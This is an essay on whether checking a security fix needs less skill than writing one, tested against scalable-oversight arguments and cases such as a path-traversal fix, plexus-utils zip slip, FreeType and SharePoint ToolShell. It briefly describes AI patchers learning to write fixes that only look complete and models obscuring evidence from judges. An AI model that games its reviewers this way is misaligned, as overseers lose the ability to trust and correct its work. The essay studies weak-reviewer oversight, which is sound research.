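# Is checking a security fix easier than writing one?

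## The oversight argument and the case of security fixes

A security fix, or patch, is a change to a program's code meant to remove a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make the program do something it should not, such as reveal a private file or run the attacker's own commands. AI systems now write such fixes. Between April and October 2025, Google's agent CodeMender contributed 72 of them to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code, according to Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026). In November 2026, Microsoft and GitHub reported on a trial in which the maintainers of six open-source projects (the people who decide which changes enter a project's official code) received 99 reports of problems found by AI, each with a proposed fix. The developers had removed 55 of the problems by 15 November, according to Centrum.cz's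 *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*.

Many plans for keeping capable AI under human control assume that judging work is easier than producing it. If so, a person or a weaker AI can supervise a stronger AI. This assumption is harder to defend for security fixes, because a fix that closes nine out of ten routes to a flaw still leaves the software open to attack.

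### A ten-line fix

Suppose someone maintains a small file server, a program that sends files from one shared folder to anyone who asks for them by name. An AI system reports a vulnerability in the server and submits a ten-line fix. The maintainer has never seen this kind of flaw and could not have written the fix, but has to accept or reject it.

The flaw is that the server obeys "../" in a file name, which means "go up one folder". An attacker who asks for "../../passwords.txt" makes the server go up two folders and send a file from outside the shared one. Security engineers call such a request a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers the vulnerability. A PoC lets people test a report instead of taking it on trust. For this reason GitHub, flooded with AI-assisted reports, now requires a working PoC with every submission (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers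 in junk security reports*, 2026).

The ten lines go through the requested file name once and delete every "../" before the server opens the file. The maintainer sends the PoC again and gets an error message instead of the passwords. The project's existing tests also pass.

The server is still open. An attacker can write "....//" where the old request had "../". Deleting the "../" in the middle of those six characters leaves the other three, which spell "../" again. The new request is a variant: another input, path or place in the code that reaches the same flaw or repeats the same mistake. It is also a bypass, since it works after the maintainer has applied the fix. (Experienced developers release incomplete fixes too.)

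Someone who knew the vulnerability class (the family of flaws with the same mechanism), in this case path traversal, would have tried this spelling early. Another class is use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory but later code still uses it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described a serious case in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A reviewer who knows the class knows what its variants are likely to look like. Variants of path traversal are mostly other ways to write a path, and variants of use-after-free are mostly other sequences of events that end at the freed memory. The AI company Anthropic (2026) maintains a public list of flaws found by AI, which includes one in the social network software Mastodon. An attacker could bypass a protection against forged server requests by writing the address as "::", an unusual but valid form.

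In review, a reviewer decides whether to accept the patcher's fix. The reviewer and the patcher may each be a human or an AI. Sending the PoC again takes a minute, but the maintainer in the example does not know how to begin finding out whether any other request would do the same damage.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers study a more general version of the maintainer's position. They use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable AI systems. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem, raised by Amodei and colleagues in 2016, of giving AI models reliable labels, rewards or criticism even after the models have reached roughly human level. No model was broadly better than people at the time, so the paper uses sandwiching, an experimental design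 from Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end.

Their own trial was a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard exam questions from the MMLU benchmark or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial was small, with 100 questions per task and four participants counted for each, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant per group. It does show that a weaker party working with a stronger one can do better than either alone. But the questions were multiple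 choice, so the right answer was always on the screen, whereas a maintainer checking a security fix has no list of the attacks that might still work.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that a weaker party's verdict can be worth something because evaluation is easier than generation. Much of the field still relies on this argument. Leike was defending recursive reward modeling, in which people judge an AI system's work with the help of AI assistants, developers train the system on those judgments, and the process moves on to harder tasks. The process can continue as long as assisted people have an edge over AI systems of similar ability, and Leike argued that they do because they only need to judge. The supposed gap between checking and producing is called the generation-verification asymmetry.

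He argued for it mostly from examples. Spectators who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. His most careful example was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted about a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 63% of decisions. Committees can also agree on a wrong decision because both missed the same mistake.

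Leike himself named exceptions, and one resembles the maintainer's case. He wrote that if a reviewer cannot run code for fear that it contains something harmful, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. A maintainer who could not have written the fix does not have that option.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual situation in deployment as one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which researchers call consultancy. In the experiments it reviews, judges were less accurate under consultancy than when two models argued opposite sides, at least when the single model had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors happened because the model obscured important evidence.

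### The argument in five steps

For security fixes, the doubt about the asymmetry comes to this:

1. A weaker reviewer can oversee a stronger patcher if checking a fix needs less skill than writing it.
2. Accepting a fix means judging it complete.
3. Judging completeness needs knowledge of the vulnerability class and a search for variants.
4. Writing the fix needs the same knowledge and the same search.
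5. So weaker reviewers can oversee stronger patchers only to a limited extent.

Premise 1 gives one way in which a weaker reviewer can succeed, and the conclusion follows only if there is no other. But a patcher might make checking easier by attaching something to the fix, such as a proof that a simple program can verify. For the argument to work, premise 1 must be that oversight works only to the extent that checking, with any such help, takes less skill than writing. Under premises 3 and 4, checking and writing require the same kind of knowledge and search, but not necessarily the same amount, so the conclusion is worded "to a limited extent" rather than "never".

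All four premises have critics. One objection to premise 1 is that a checker need not be stronger or weaker in any simple sense. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a model of the same size from a different family caught errors as well as a much stronger model. On TriviaQA, where models have to produce an answer instead of picking one, stronger checkers did better. A missed variant looks more like a TriviaQA error, because catching it depends on whether the checker has a specific piece of knowledge.

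A commenter in the forum thread *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected early on that selecting for work that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects for work that fools the reviewer. A patcher trained on approvals could learn to write fixes that only look complete. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) similarly warns that strong models may write code too complex for a weak evaluator to understand. It proposes making them write in a rigid, heavily annotated form, so that the evaluator only has to check a limited set of stated rules.

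Premise 2 describes what a reviewer ought to do, but practice is looser. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, reported in Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), about a quarter of maintainers had no check in place for AI-assisted code, and others trusted contributors they knew. A maintainer might also reasonably accept a partial fix that stops the known attack and ask for the rest later. That is a decision about risk, not oversight of the patcher's claim to have fixed the flaw, so premise 2 still holds if "accepting" means accepting that claim. The reviewer then lacks an adequate standard for checking the claim. As *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out, the studies that find verification easier than generation compare producing a solution with checking one against a given standard. "No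 route remains" is a standard of sorts, but it doesn't include a list of the routes to check.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason for thinking checking is easier, which is that generation involves searching a vast space of possibilities and evaluation does not. Sudoku fits this description because a finished grid is trivial to check, and Wei uses it as the opening example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. But checking the ten-line fix also requires a search. Calling the fix complete is a claim about every request that anyone could send, so a reviewer who wants to test that claim has to look for a request that breaks the fix.

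There are two promising ways to resist this. The first is to do the work in advance. Wei notes that a good enough set of tests makes checking a program quick, although following someone else's code line by line can take as long as writing it. The second is to design the fix so that it is easier to check. The patcher could have left the spelling of the name alone and made the server work out where the file really is, then refuse anything outside the shared folder. The reviewer would then have one rule to check and wouldn't need to think up a list of spellings. The reviewer would still need some knowledge of this class of bug. A file system can contain links that sit inside the shared folder and point out of it, and a reviewer who has never heard of them won't ask whether the new code follows them before deciding whether to allow access.

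*Broken by Default* (2026) reports an experiment that seems to directly contradict Premise 4. It took 89 AI-written programs, each with a vulnerability confirmed by an automated prover, and asked the model that had written each one to review its security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. Author and reviewer were the same model and so had the same knowledge, yet reviewing still went better than writing. This gives a maintainer only limited reassurance, because every program in the set was vulnerable and a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 89 out of 89. Approving a fix also takes more than finding one flaw, since the reviewer must rule out every remaining route to one.

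### Difficulty and volume

Two complaints about human review of AI-written code often appear together. One is that a fix may be too difficult for the reviewer to judge, even with as much time as they need. The other is that there may not be enough reviewer hours to check everything that arrives.

The public record of Project Glasswing shows the volume problem. In this programme, Anthropic has used its Claude models since April 2026 to look for flaws in important software. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects, according to Anthropic. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and released fixes for 629, about one in eight. Anthropic calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step.

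Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported a bleaker count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Of 5,276 entries in Anthropic's ledger that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn, 217 had the status "fixed", and another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) worked out that the two counts are compatible, because 629 flaws have a fix and 217 of those are also marked "fixed" in the ledger. It added that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone. The trend is hard to dismiss on either count. Garrity's table in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that between 8 September and 2 November the total rose by 11,813 findings and the number marked fixed rose by 15.

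The queue is mostly findings waiting for confirmation and flaws waiting for a fix, and only some of it can be finished fixes waiting for a reviewer. But the same few people confirm the findings, write the fixes and review them. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks and reported that some maintainers had asked for slower disclosure so they could keep up.

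Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, generalizes from this mismatch, arguing that review works only when author and reviewer handle code at similar rates. A colleague can read the few hundred careful lines a developer writes in a day, but a model writes as much in seconds, so the queue grows until reviewers approve whatever looks right. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) concludes that AI agents should review the code that AI agents write, with people kept for high-risk changes and for cases where the agents are unsure.

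That paper also raises the problem of difficulty, arguing that a person reading AI-written changes on a screen is badly placed to catch subtle errors. It reports no new experiment, and it concedes that a model may miss in review the same kind of flaw it tends to produce. AI reviewers can supply almost any number of hours, which may well solve the volume problem, but even a thousand of them will approve the ten-line fix if none thinks of "....//". The five-step argument is only about difficulty, so it would be just as strong or weak for a maintainer who had a single fix to judge and a free month to do it.

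## What a complete security fix is

A maintainer with one fix to judge and a free month to do it in still needs to know what to look for. A security fix is complete if four things are true of the program afterwards:

1. The reported attack fails.
2. Every variant of that attack fails.
3. The program still does what its developers intend it to do.
4. The change has added no new vulnerability.

The ten-line fix to the file server stops the reported attack but not variants such as "....//". It also breaks valid requests that the project's tests did not cover. For example, a request for "manuals/../readme.txt" goes into one folder and back out, so it never leaves the shared folder and should work. But the fix deletes the "../", so the server looks for "manuals/readme.txt", which is a different file.

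Published definitions of a complete fix differ. *SoK* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tools that write security fixes automatically, gives three conditions: the fix removes the given vulnerability, introduces no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserves the original functionality. The first condition covers both the reported attack and its variants, which are worth separating because they need very different kinds of checking. Maddie Stone worked at Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) calls a fix correct if it no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability, and comprehensive if it is applied everywhere it is needed. A fix must be both to count as complete.

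A plausible fix stops the known PoC and passes the existing tests, whether or not it is correct. The ten-line fix is plausible but incomplete. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), another survey of the same field, uses "plausible" in much the same way, for a fix that has passed a security check that may have been inadequate, such as a handful of test cases.

Even strict tests of AI-written fixes may measure only part of what makes a fix complete. In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a fix as successful when the original proof-of-concept exploit no longer works. They chose this standard because passing a project's ordinary tests proves too little, and they point to incomplete official fixes in three popular Python packages, PyYAML, Pillow and Django. But a fix that stops the original exploit and leaves a variant open would also pass their test.

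### A claim about every input

A reviewer can check whether a fix stops the reported attack by running the fixed program once. To define what stopping every variant of the attack requires, let V be the set of all inputs that exploit the flaw in the old program, and let P′ be the program after the fix. The fix stops every variant only if P′ handles every input in V without harm. A single input in V that still does damage disproves this, but harmless runs prove it only if they cover all of V.

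A reviewer can't find the dangerous file names by trying every possible name. There are about 3.6 × 10^39 names of exactly twenty characters, counting only the 95 characters that an English keyboard can type, and trying a billion of them every second would take about 10^23 years. But testing a given suspicious name takes seconds. The reviewer sends it to the old server to see whether it is an attack, and then to the new one to see whether the attack still works.

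In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one AI agent attacks the fixes that another writes. When the attacker finds no working attack, they conclude only that this particular search did not find one within its budget.

Confirming that a fix preserves intended behaviour and adds no new vulnerabilities also involves every possible input, and in principle it is just as hard. In practice the reviewer has more help with intended behaviour. A project's tests record years of decisions about what the program should do, and users complain when an update breaks something, though not about a variant, which they never see.

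A reviewer can sometimes show that a claim holds for every input without trying them all, for example when the server applies a single rule about where files may be located. Whether this is possible depends mostly on whether the fix removes the root cause.

### Removing the cause or blocking a route

The root cause of a vulnerability is the faulty code or assumption that makes the attack possible. It may be some distance from where the program goes wrong, so Hu and colleagues distinguish the lines that contain a vulnerability from the lines a developer has to change. A fix can block the route the PoC took without correcting the root cause.

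FreeType, a library that draws fonts, is a good example because the two fixes are nearly identical. One of its functions loads images embedded in font files and multiplies each image's dimensions to work out how much memory to set aside. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported that the result could be too large for the variable holding it. The number then wraps round to a small one, and FreeType writes the image past the end of that memory. FreeType's developers added a check that rejects any image more than 32,767 pixels wide or high.

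But the function had already copied the width and height from 32-bit numbers into 16-bit ones, which cannot hold anything above 65,535. A width of 65,537 becomes 1. That passes the check, so the function sets aside memory for an image one pixel wide and then reads in the image at its real width. In October 2020, Project Zero found attackers exploiting this in Chrome. The second fix applies the same limit of 32,767 a few lines earlier, to the original numbers. Stone points out that putting the check there in 2014 would have stopped both attacks. A reviewer at the time could have confirmed that the new check prevented the reported overflow without noticing that the numbers it checked had already been cut to 16 bits.

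Stone (2022) describes other, cruder cases. An iOS fix checked that a size was below a maximum but set no minimum. Fixes to Windows and Chromium blocked the path that the known exploit had used, but attackers triggered the original flaw through another path.

Microsoft's repairs to JScript, an old scripting engine in Internet Explorer, failed repeatedly and in several ways. The engine's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program has finished with, lost track of certain variables, so a malicious script could make the engine use memory that had already been freed (a use-after-free). Attackers exploited four flaws of this type in about two years. According to Stone, the proof of concept for the reported attack still worked after the September 2019 fix. A second fix in November stopped that attack and a variant that changed two lines of the script to trigger the flaw through a different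 built-in function. In January 2020, attackers used a version that referred to the function's arguments by name instead of by number. Microsoft patched another variant in April.

### The plexus-utils fix

A better repair for the file server would find the requested file's real location and refuse the request if that location is outside the shared folder. The developers of plexus-utils, a library that many Java developers use when building software, made almost exactly this fix in 2016, but it still left a gap. Iranmanesh and colleagues use this case as their opening example.

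The library unpacks archives such as zip files. These were the lines that mattered:

```
File f = FileUtils.resolveFile(dir, entryName);
...
new FileOutputStream(f);
```

The first line combines `dir`, the folder the library is unpacking into, with `entryName`, the name the archive gives to one of its files, to get a location. The last line opens that location for writing, and nothing in between checks whether it is inside `dir`. If the archive contains a file named "../escape.txt", the library writes it to the folder above `dir`. Security researchers call this attack zip slip.

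The 2016 fix added a check straight after the first line. It compared the full paths of the new file and the target folder, and refused the file unless its path began with the folder's path. If the target is /tmp/x/target, the file "../escape.txt" would land at /tmp/x/escape.txt, which does not begin with /tmp/x/target, so the library refuses it. It also refuses "../../../etc/passwd" and every other chain of "../" that ends up higher in the file system. The fix therefore stops the PoC and many variants.

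Now suppose the archive contains a file named "../target_EVIL/f". The two paths are:

```
/tmp/x/target
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f
```

All thirteen characters of the first path match the start of the second. Java's `startsWith` function compares characters without checking where folder names end, so it returns true, and the library writes the file into a neighbouring folder.

The developers closed this gap in 2025, more than nine years later, with a new condition for refusing a file:

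```
if (!canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath + File.separator)
    && !canonicalFilePath.equals(canonicalDirPath))
```

`File.separator` is the character between folder names, a slash on Linux. The library now looks for /tmp/x/target/, with the slash at the end. The neighbouring folder has an underscore in that position, so the comparison fails and the library refuses the file. The second line preserves intended behaviour. Without it, the library would refuse an archive entry for the target folder itself, whose path has no final slash. "Canonical" means that the code first works out the real location of both paths, following any links.

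To catch the flaw, a reviewer in 2016 had to remember that `startsWith` compares characters, know that the target folder's path comes without a final slash, and see that an attacker could therefore aim at a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the target's full name. None of this is advanced, but it takes more than a general knowledge of path traversal, which the developers plainly had. Iranmanesh and colleagues say the first fix correctly identified the weakness and the dangerous line, and got only the boundary wrong.

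This supports the premise that checking and writing draw on the same knowledge. Anyone who had noticed the missing slash could have added it, and a patcher who had noticed it would have done so. But a reviewer who asked "which paths begin with these characters but lie outside the folder?" would have found an answer within minutes. The same mistake also appears in other projects' official fixes, so a reviewer who has seen it once can check the next fix for it almost at a glance.

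The remaining attack was weaker than the original. An attacker could reach only folders whose names begin with the target folder's name, and would have to know or guess such a name. For example, someone unpacking archives into /srv/app would be at risk if /srv/app-config also existed, but many users would have had no such folder. The flaw was still serious enough to receive its own entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-67030, after someone else rediscovered it.

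### Hard cases

A developer can stop an attack and all its variants by deleting the feature that contains the flaw. If plexus-utils no longer unpacked archives, no archive could make it write anywhere. But this fix is incomplete unless the developers decide they no longer intend to offer the feature. Under Li and colleagues' wording, a fix must preserve the original functionality, so every such removal would be a failure. That seems too strict. Microsoft, for example, could reasonably have switched off JScript, a legacy engine that Internet Explorer 11 still enabled by default, and accepted the complaints. Deletion also makes the fix much easier to review, because instead of imagining attacks, the reviewer only has to ask who still needs the feature, which maintainers are often well placed to answer.

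It is harder to judge whether a fix is complete when the code has been copied. Apple and Microsoft both took copies of Adobe's font software more than twenty years ago and developed them separately. In November 2014 a researcher reported to Microsoft that one font instruction mishandled a negative number, which let a malicious font read and write memory that it should not reach. Six years later attackers exploited the same mistake in another instruction in Apple's copy. Stone lists this as a variant but doubts that anyone could have expected Apple to pick up Microsoft's fix. Whether a fix is complete should depend only on the program it changes, since it would be odd to call Microsoft's fix incomplete when Microsoft could not change Apple's code.

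Within one program, a complete fix should cover similar code that has the same flaw. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), a study of the Linux kernel, lists failure to check similar modules as one of three common causes of incomplete fixes. Its search tool, which looks for places where an existing fix pattern is missing, found one new case and one hidden case.

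The hardest question is what to do about another flaw of the same class nearby. Between August 2019 and April 2020, researchers and then attackers found three use-after-free flaws in the part of Chrome for Android that plays copy-protected media:

- In August, a researcher reported that registering a decryption module twice left a stale entry behind in a table.
- In September, another researcher reported that an audio component kept a pointer to an object after the program had released it.
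- In April, a report came in of a second audio component that kept the same kind of stale pointer. Attackers had already exploited it.

Stone considers the two audio flaws essentially the same bug, but concedes that the table flaw is arguably not a variant. Two flaws can reasonably be treated as the same bug if the same correction, applied wherever the program needed it, would have closed both. Dropping the old pointer would have fixed both audio components, so a fix to only one of them was incomplete. Dropping that pointer would not have fixed the table flaw, which was therefore a separate bug, although it was a good reason to inspect the whole area.

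The test depends on how broadly a reviewer describes the correction. "Drop this pointer" covers two of the flaws, while "keep track of who is using the module" covers all three. Two competent reviewers could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the fix was complete. Someone who doesn't know the vulnerability class is in a worse position, because they tend to describe the mistake in terms of the one line the report mentions.

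Any flaw that a fix creates counts against it. In November 2019, Chrome's developers repaired an error in how the browser's JavaScript engine inferred the type of a loop variable. The engine did not handle the case where a loop adds infinity to minus infinity, which gives a result that is not a number. The fix checked for this case but assumed that the step size stayed the same throughout the loop, and a script can change it partway through. The next fix was more cautious and made the engine stop inferring the type whenever the step could be infinite. It closed the old flaw but introduced a new vulnerability, which gave attackers a wider choice of type errors to exploit.

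A fix can be complete in one version of a program and be undone by a later change. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traced a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that its developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016, and that attackers had exploited by 2022. The 2013 fix may well have been complete when a reviewer approved it.

### How often official fixes fall short

The broadest count comes from Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*. Using the US government's National Vulnerability Database, they collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They then searched each project's history for further changes whose descriptions mentioned the vulnerability's catalogue number or the original fix. If all the changes for a vulnerability arrived within a day, they treated them as one fix delivered in pieces. That left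 440 vulnerabilities, or 14.2% of the total, with a follow-up change.

A follow-up can be harmless, so they read a random 50 of the 440. In 26, the first fix had left the vulnerability partly open. In 17, it had introduced an error, and four cases belonged to both groups. The remaining 11 had only harmless follow-ups, such as extra tests or documentation. Multiplying 26/50 by 14.2% suggests that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete, and the same calculation with 17/50 suggests that about 5% introduced an error. Because they read only 50 cases, the incomplete share could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 9% from sampling error alone.

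The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses follow-ups whose descriptions did not mention the original fix, as well as gaps that nobody had found yet. The median incomplete fix was in place for 181.5 days before the developers completed it. Half of all the security fixes changed seven lines of code or fewer, compared with a median of 16 for other bug fixes, so reviewers probably did not miss the gaps because they had too much code to read.

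People who look for gaps find many more. Iranmanesh and colleagues assembled 101 known vulnerabilities in Java and C/C++ projects, wrote their own PoCs and ran them against the official fixes. At least one PoC still worked in 40 of the 101. They picked vulnerabilities that they could reproduce and test, so this is not an estimate for fixes in general. They also checked each project's later history and could confidently tell whether 23 of the gaps had been closed. Developers had closed 14 of these, half of them more than two years after the official fix, and the other nine were still open in August 2026. Some of the gaps are in functions that an attacker may be unable to reach, so an open gap is not always exploitable.

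Google instead counts how many zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available, closely resemble a flaw that was already public. In 2020, six out of 24 did. Stone found at least nine out of 18 in the first half of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives 17 out of 41 for the whole year. Eight of those 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021.

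These percentages are shares of successful attacks, so they don't mean that 40% of fixes fail. Nobody counts the fixes that attackers tried and failed to get round. Not every variant on the list points to an incomplete fix, either. The 17 include the Safari flaw and a Windows flaw whose fix Microsoft's developers had also undone by accident. Google suspects a mixture of reasons for the rise since 2020 and offers four possible ones: defenders may be better at recognising variants, defenders may be better at catching attacks that use them, attackers may be relying on them more, or developers may be fixing flaws less thoroughly.

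### ToolShell

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, and many customers run it on their own servers. Microsoft fixed two flaws in it in the regular monthly update for July 2025. *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), a post from Microsoft's security blog copied by RedGem, describes CVE-2025-49706 as a spoofing flaw, which lets an attacker pass for someone else, and CVE-2025-49704 as one that lets an attacker run code on the server remotely. The update was meant to stop a chain of attacks that The Hacker News (2025) calls ToolShell.

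On 19 July, Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) warned that attackers were breaking into customers' SharePoint servers. In an early version, which survives in GCVE's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), Microsoft called the flaw a variant of CVE-2025-49706 and said that no fix was available yet. An organisation that had installed the July update on the day it came out was still open to attack, and for the moment could only apply the workarounds Microsoft suggested.

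On 20 July Microsoft revised the notice to include guidance on fixes and a second new flaw, CVE-2025-53771. It then released updates for the 2019 edition of SharePoint, followed by the 2016 edition. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It added CVE-2025-53770 on 20 July and the two older flaws on 22 July, according to its *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025).

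Microsoft acknowledged that its first fix, released in July, had not dealt with every variant. In a notice that DefenseStorm (2025) reproduced on 21 July, the company said that attackers were exploiting vulnerabilities "partially addressed by the July Security Update". It also said that each new update included "more robust protections" than the one it followed.

Microsoft first tied the bypass, CVE-2025-53770, to the spoofing flaw, but later compared the new fix with the fix for the remote code flaw. When The Hacker News asked about this, a spokesperson said that the company was putting updates first and correcting inaccuracies as necessary, and that the current text was right. Microsoft gave these two accounts within a few days, even though it had written the software and both sets of fixes. An outside reviewer of the July update would have had less information. The public notices do not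 explain how Microsoft reviewed that update, so it's impossible to say whether its reviewers lacked the relevant knowledge, the time or something else.

### Are the known failures typical?

Fixes that work rarely get written about. ToolShell and the JScript flaws are well known because attackers succeeded, and Google's counts start from successful attacks. Attackers also have good reason to start from an old flaw, since the old exploit gives them most of a new one. Exploited flaws would therefore include many variants even if incomplete fixes were rare. Google's latest review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 zero-days for 2025 and acknowledges that its trends rest on detected and disclosed cases.

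Haste may explain a good deal as well. Developers writing a fix while attackers are inside their customers' servers have to choose between speed and thoroughness, and both Stone and Google accept that the two can conflict. A rushed fix is poor evidence of what the same developers would write with more time. The Linux kernel study gives the objection some further support, because it found that incomplete fixes had become rarer over time. Incomplete fixes usually take two to seven months to be discovered, so undiscovered cases could explain a drop in the most recent months but are unlikely to explain a longer decline.

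These objections don't apply to some of the evidence. Li and Paxson did not select vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, and in 78.8% of their cases the developers had a fix ready by the time the flaw became public. FreeType's first fix followed a researcher's report, not an attack. Mozilla was not rushed when it fixed a use-after-free flaw in Firefox, which it found in November 2018 and fixed in December 2019, yet in April 2020 it had to fix a closely related flaw a few function calls away. Mozilla marked the second flaw as exploited, though Stone has doubts about that.

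None of these studies compares hurried fixes with careful ones for similar flaws, so the share of failures caused by haste is unknown. Extra reviewers would help mainly with those failures. The plexus-utils check stood for more than nine years in a widely used library, and catching its flaw required someone to ask about a neighboring folder.

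## Three meanings of "easier" and what complexity theory says

The claim that checking is easier than writing can mean that checking takes less time or computation, that it takes less expertise, or that it gives the right answer more often for the same effort. The plexus-utils fix is good evidence only for the claim about time. A reviewer who knew how `startsWith` works could probably have found the gap faster than the developers wrote the check, but one who didn't could have studied the same line for hours without finding it.

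### Time, expertise and reliability

Checking can also take less expertise but more time than writing. One of Wei's examples is an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. A patient reader could do most of that checking without being able to write the essay. Similarly, if a program accepts only a few thousand different inputs, someone who knows nothing about security can have a computer try them all, even if an expert needed only a minute to write the fix.

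*Broken by Default* provides evidence about reliability, because the AI models in its experiment caught many flaws when they reviewed their own vulnerable programs, with no more expertise than they had when writing them.

An overseer's reliability should be measured by how many incomplete fixes they catch and how many good ones they reject, rather than by overall accuracy. Judging from Li and Paxson's figures, about 7% of official fixes are incomplete, or 70 in every 1,000. A reviewer who accepts all 1,000 without reading them is right 930 times. Suppose a more careful reviewer catches 50 of the 70 incomplete fixes but wrongly rejects 93 complete ones. This reviewer is right only 887 times, yet lets through 20 incomplete fixes instead of 70.

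Oversight by weaker reviewers depends on the claim that checking a fix takes less expertise than writing one. A weaker reviewer is someone who knows less than the patcher or reasons less well. More funding can get that reviewer more hours and faster computers, but can't quickly supply the missing knowledge. If checking were ten times faster than writing but took the same knowledge, one expert could check the work of ten others. That would shorten the queue at Project Glasswing, but it wouldn't help a maintainer who has never heard of path traversal. It also wouldn't help that maintainer if experts were more reliable as reviewers than as authors.

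Some people who accept the slogan also accept this limit. *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner's recent blog* quotes Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as agreeing that evaluation is easier than generation, but adding that GPT-2 or even GPT-3, earlier OpenAI models, could not reliably have detected a malicious GPT-4.

### Why Sudoku fits the slogan

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, makes the claim about time precise. It sorts yes-or-no questions into classes. A question is in the class P if some program can always answer it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check within the same kind of limit on steps.

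"Does this Sudoku puzzle have a solution?" is a question in NP, and the certificate is a filled-in grid. A program checks the grid by confirming that it keeps the printed clues and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Finding the grid can take much longer. A puzzle with 30 clues has 51 empty cells, which can be filled in about 4.6 × 10^48 ways. Good solvers try only a tiny fraction of these, but nobody has published a method whose running time stays within a fixed power of the grid's size as puzzles grow to 16 by 16, 25 by 25 and larger.

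Whether P and NP are the same class is the most famous open question in computer science. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, informally describes it as whether everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971, according to Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. The question was still open in late November 2026, when Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reported on that autumn's wave of AI proofs in mathematics.

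Sudoku is a persuasive example because all three meanings of "easier" hold for it. Checking a grid takes seconds, needs no skill beyond recognising digits, and rarely goes wrong. But a proof that P differs from NP would show only that, for some problems, checking a solution takes fewer steps than finding one. It wouldn't show whether a person who can't solve a problem knows enough to check a solution.

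### "For every input"

A security fix has no obvious counterpart to the filled-in grid. To see why, suppose for simplicity that the old program behaves as its developers intend on every input that does no damage. One test on one input x can then cover all four conditions for a complete fix. The reviewer runs the old program and the fixed one on x. If the old program did damage, the fixed one must do none. If the old program did no damage, the fixed one must give the same result as before. Write OK(f, x) when a fix f passes this test on x. The patcher's task is to make this statement true:

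```
there is a fix f such that, for every input x, OK(f, x)
```

The ten-line fix to the file server fails the test on the valid request "manuals/../readme.txt" and on the attack "....//....//passwords.txt". The old server answered the attack with an error because no folder is named "....", but the fixed server sends the passwords. A reviewer who tried only requests that had worked against the old server would miss this attack.

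Without the requirement to keep old results, a patcher could pass on every input by deleting the whole program.

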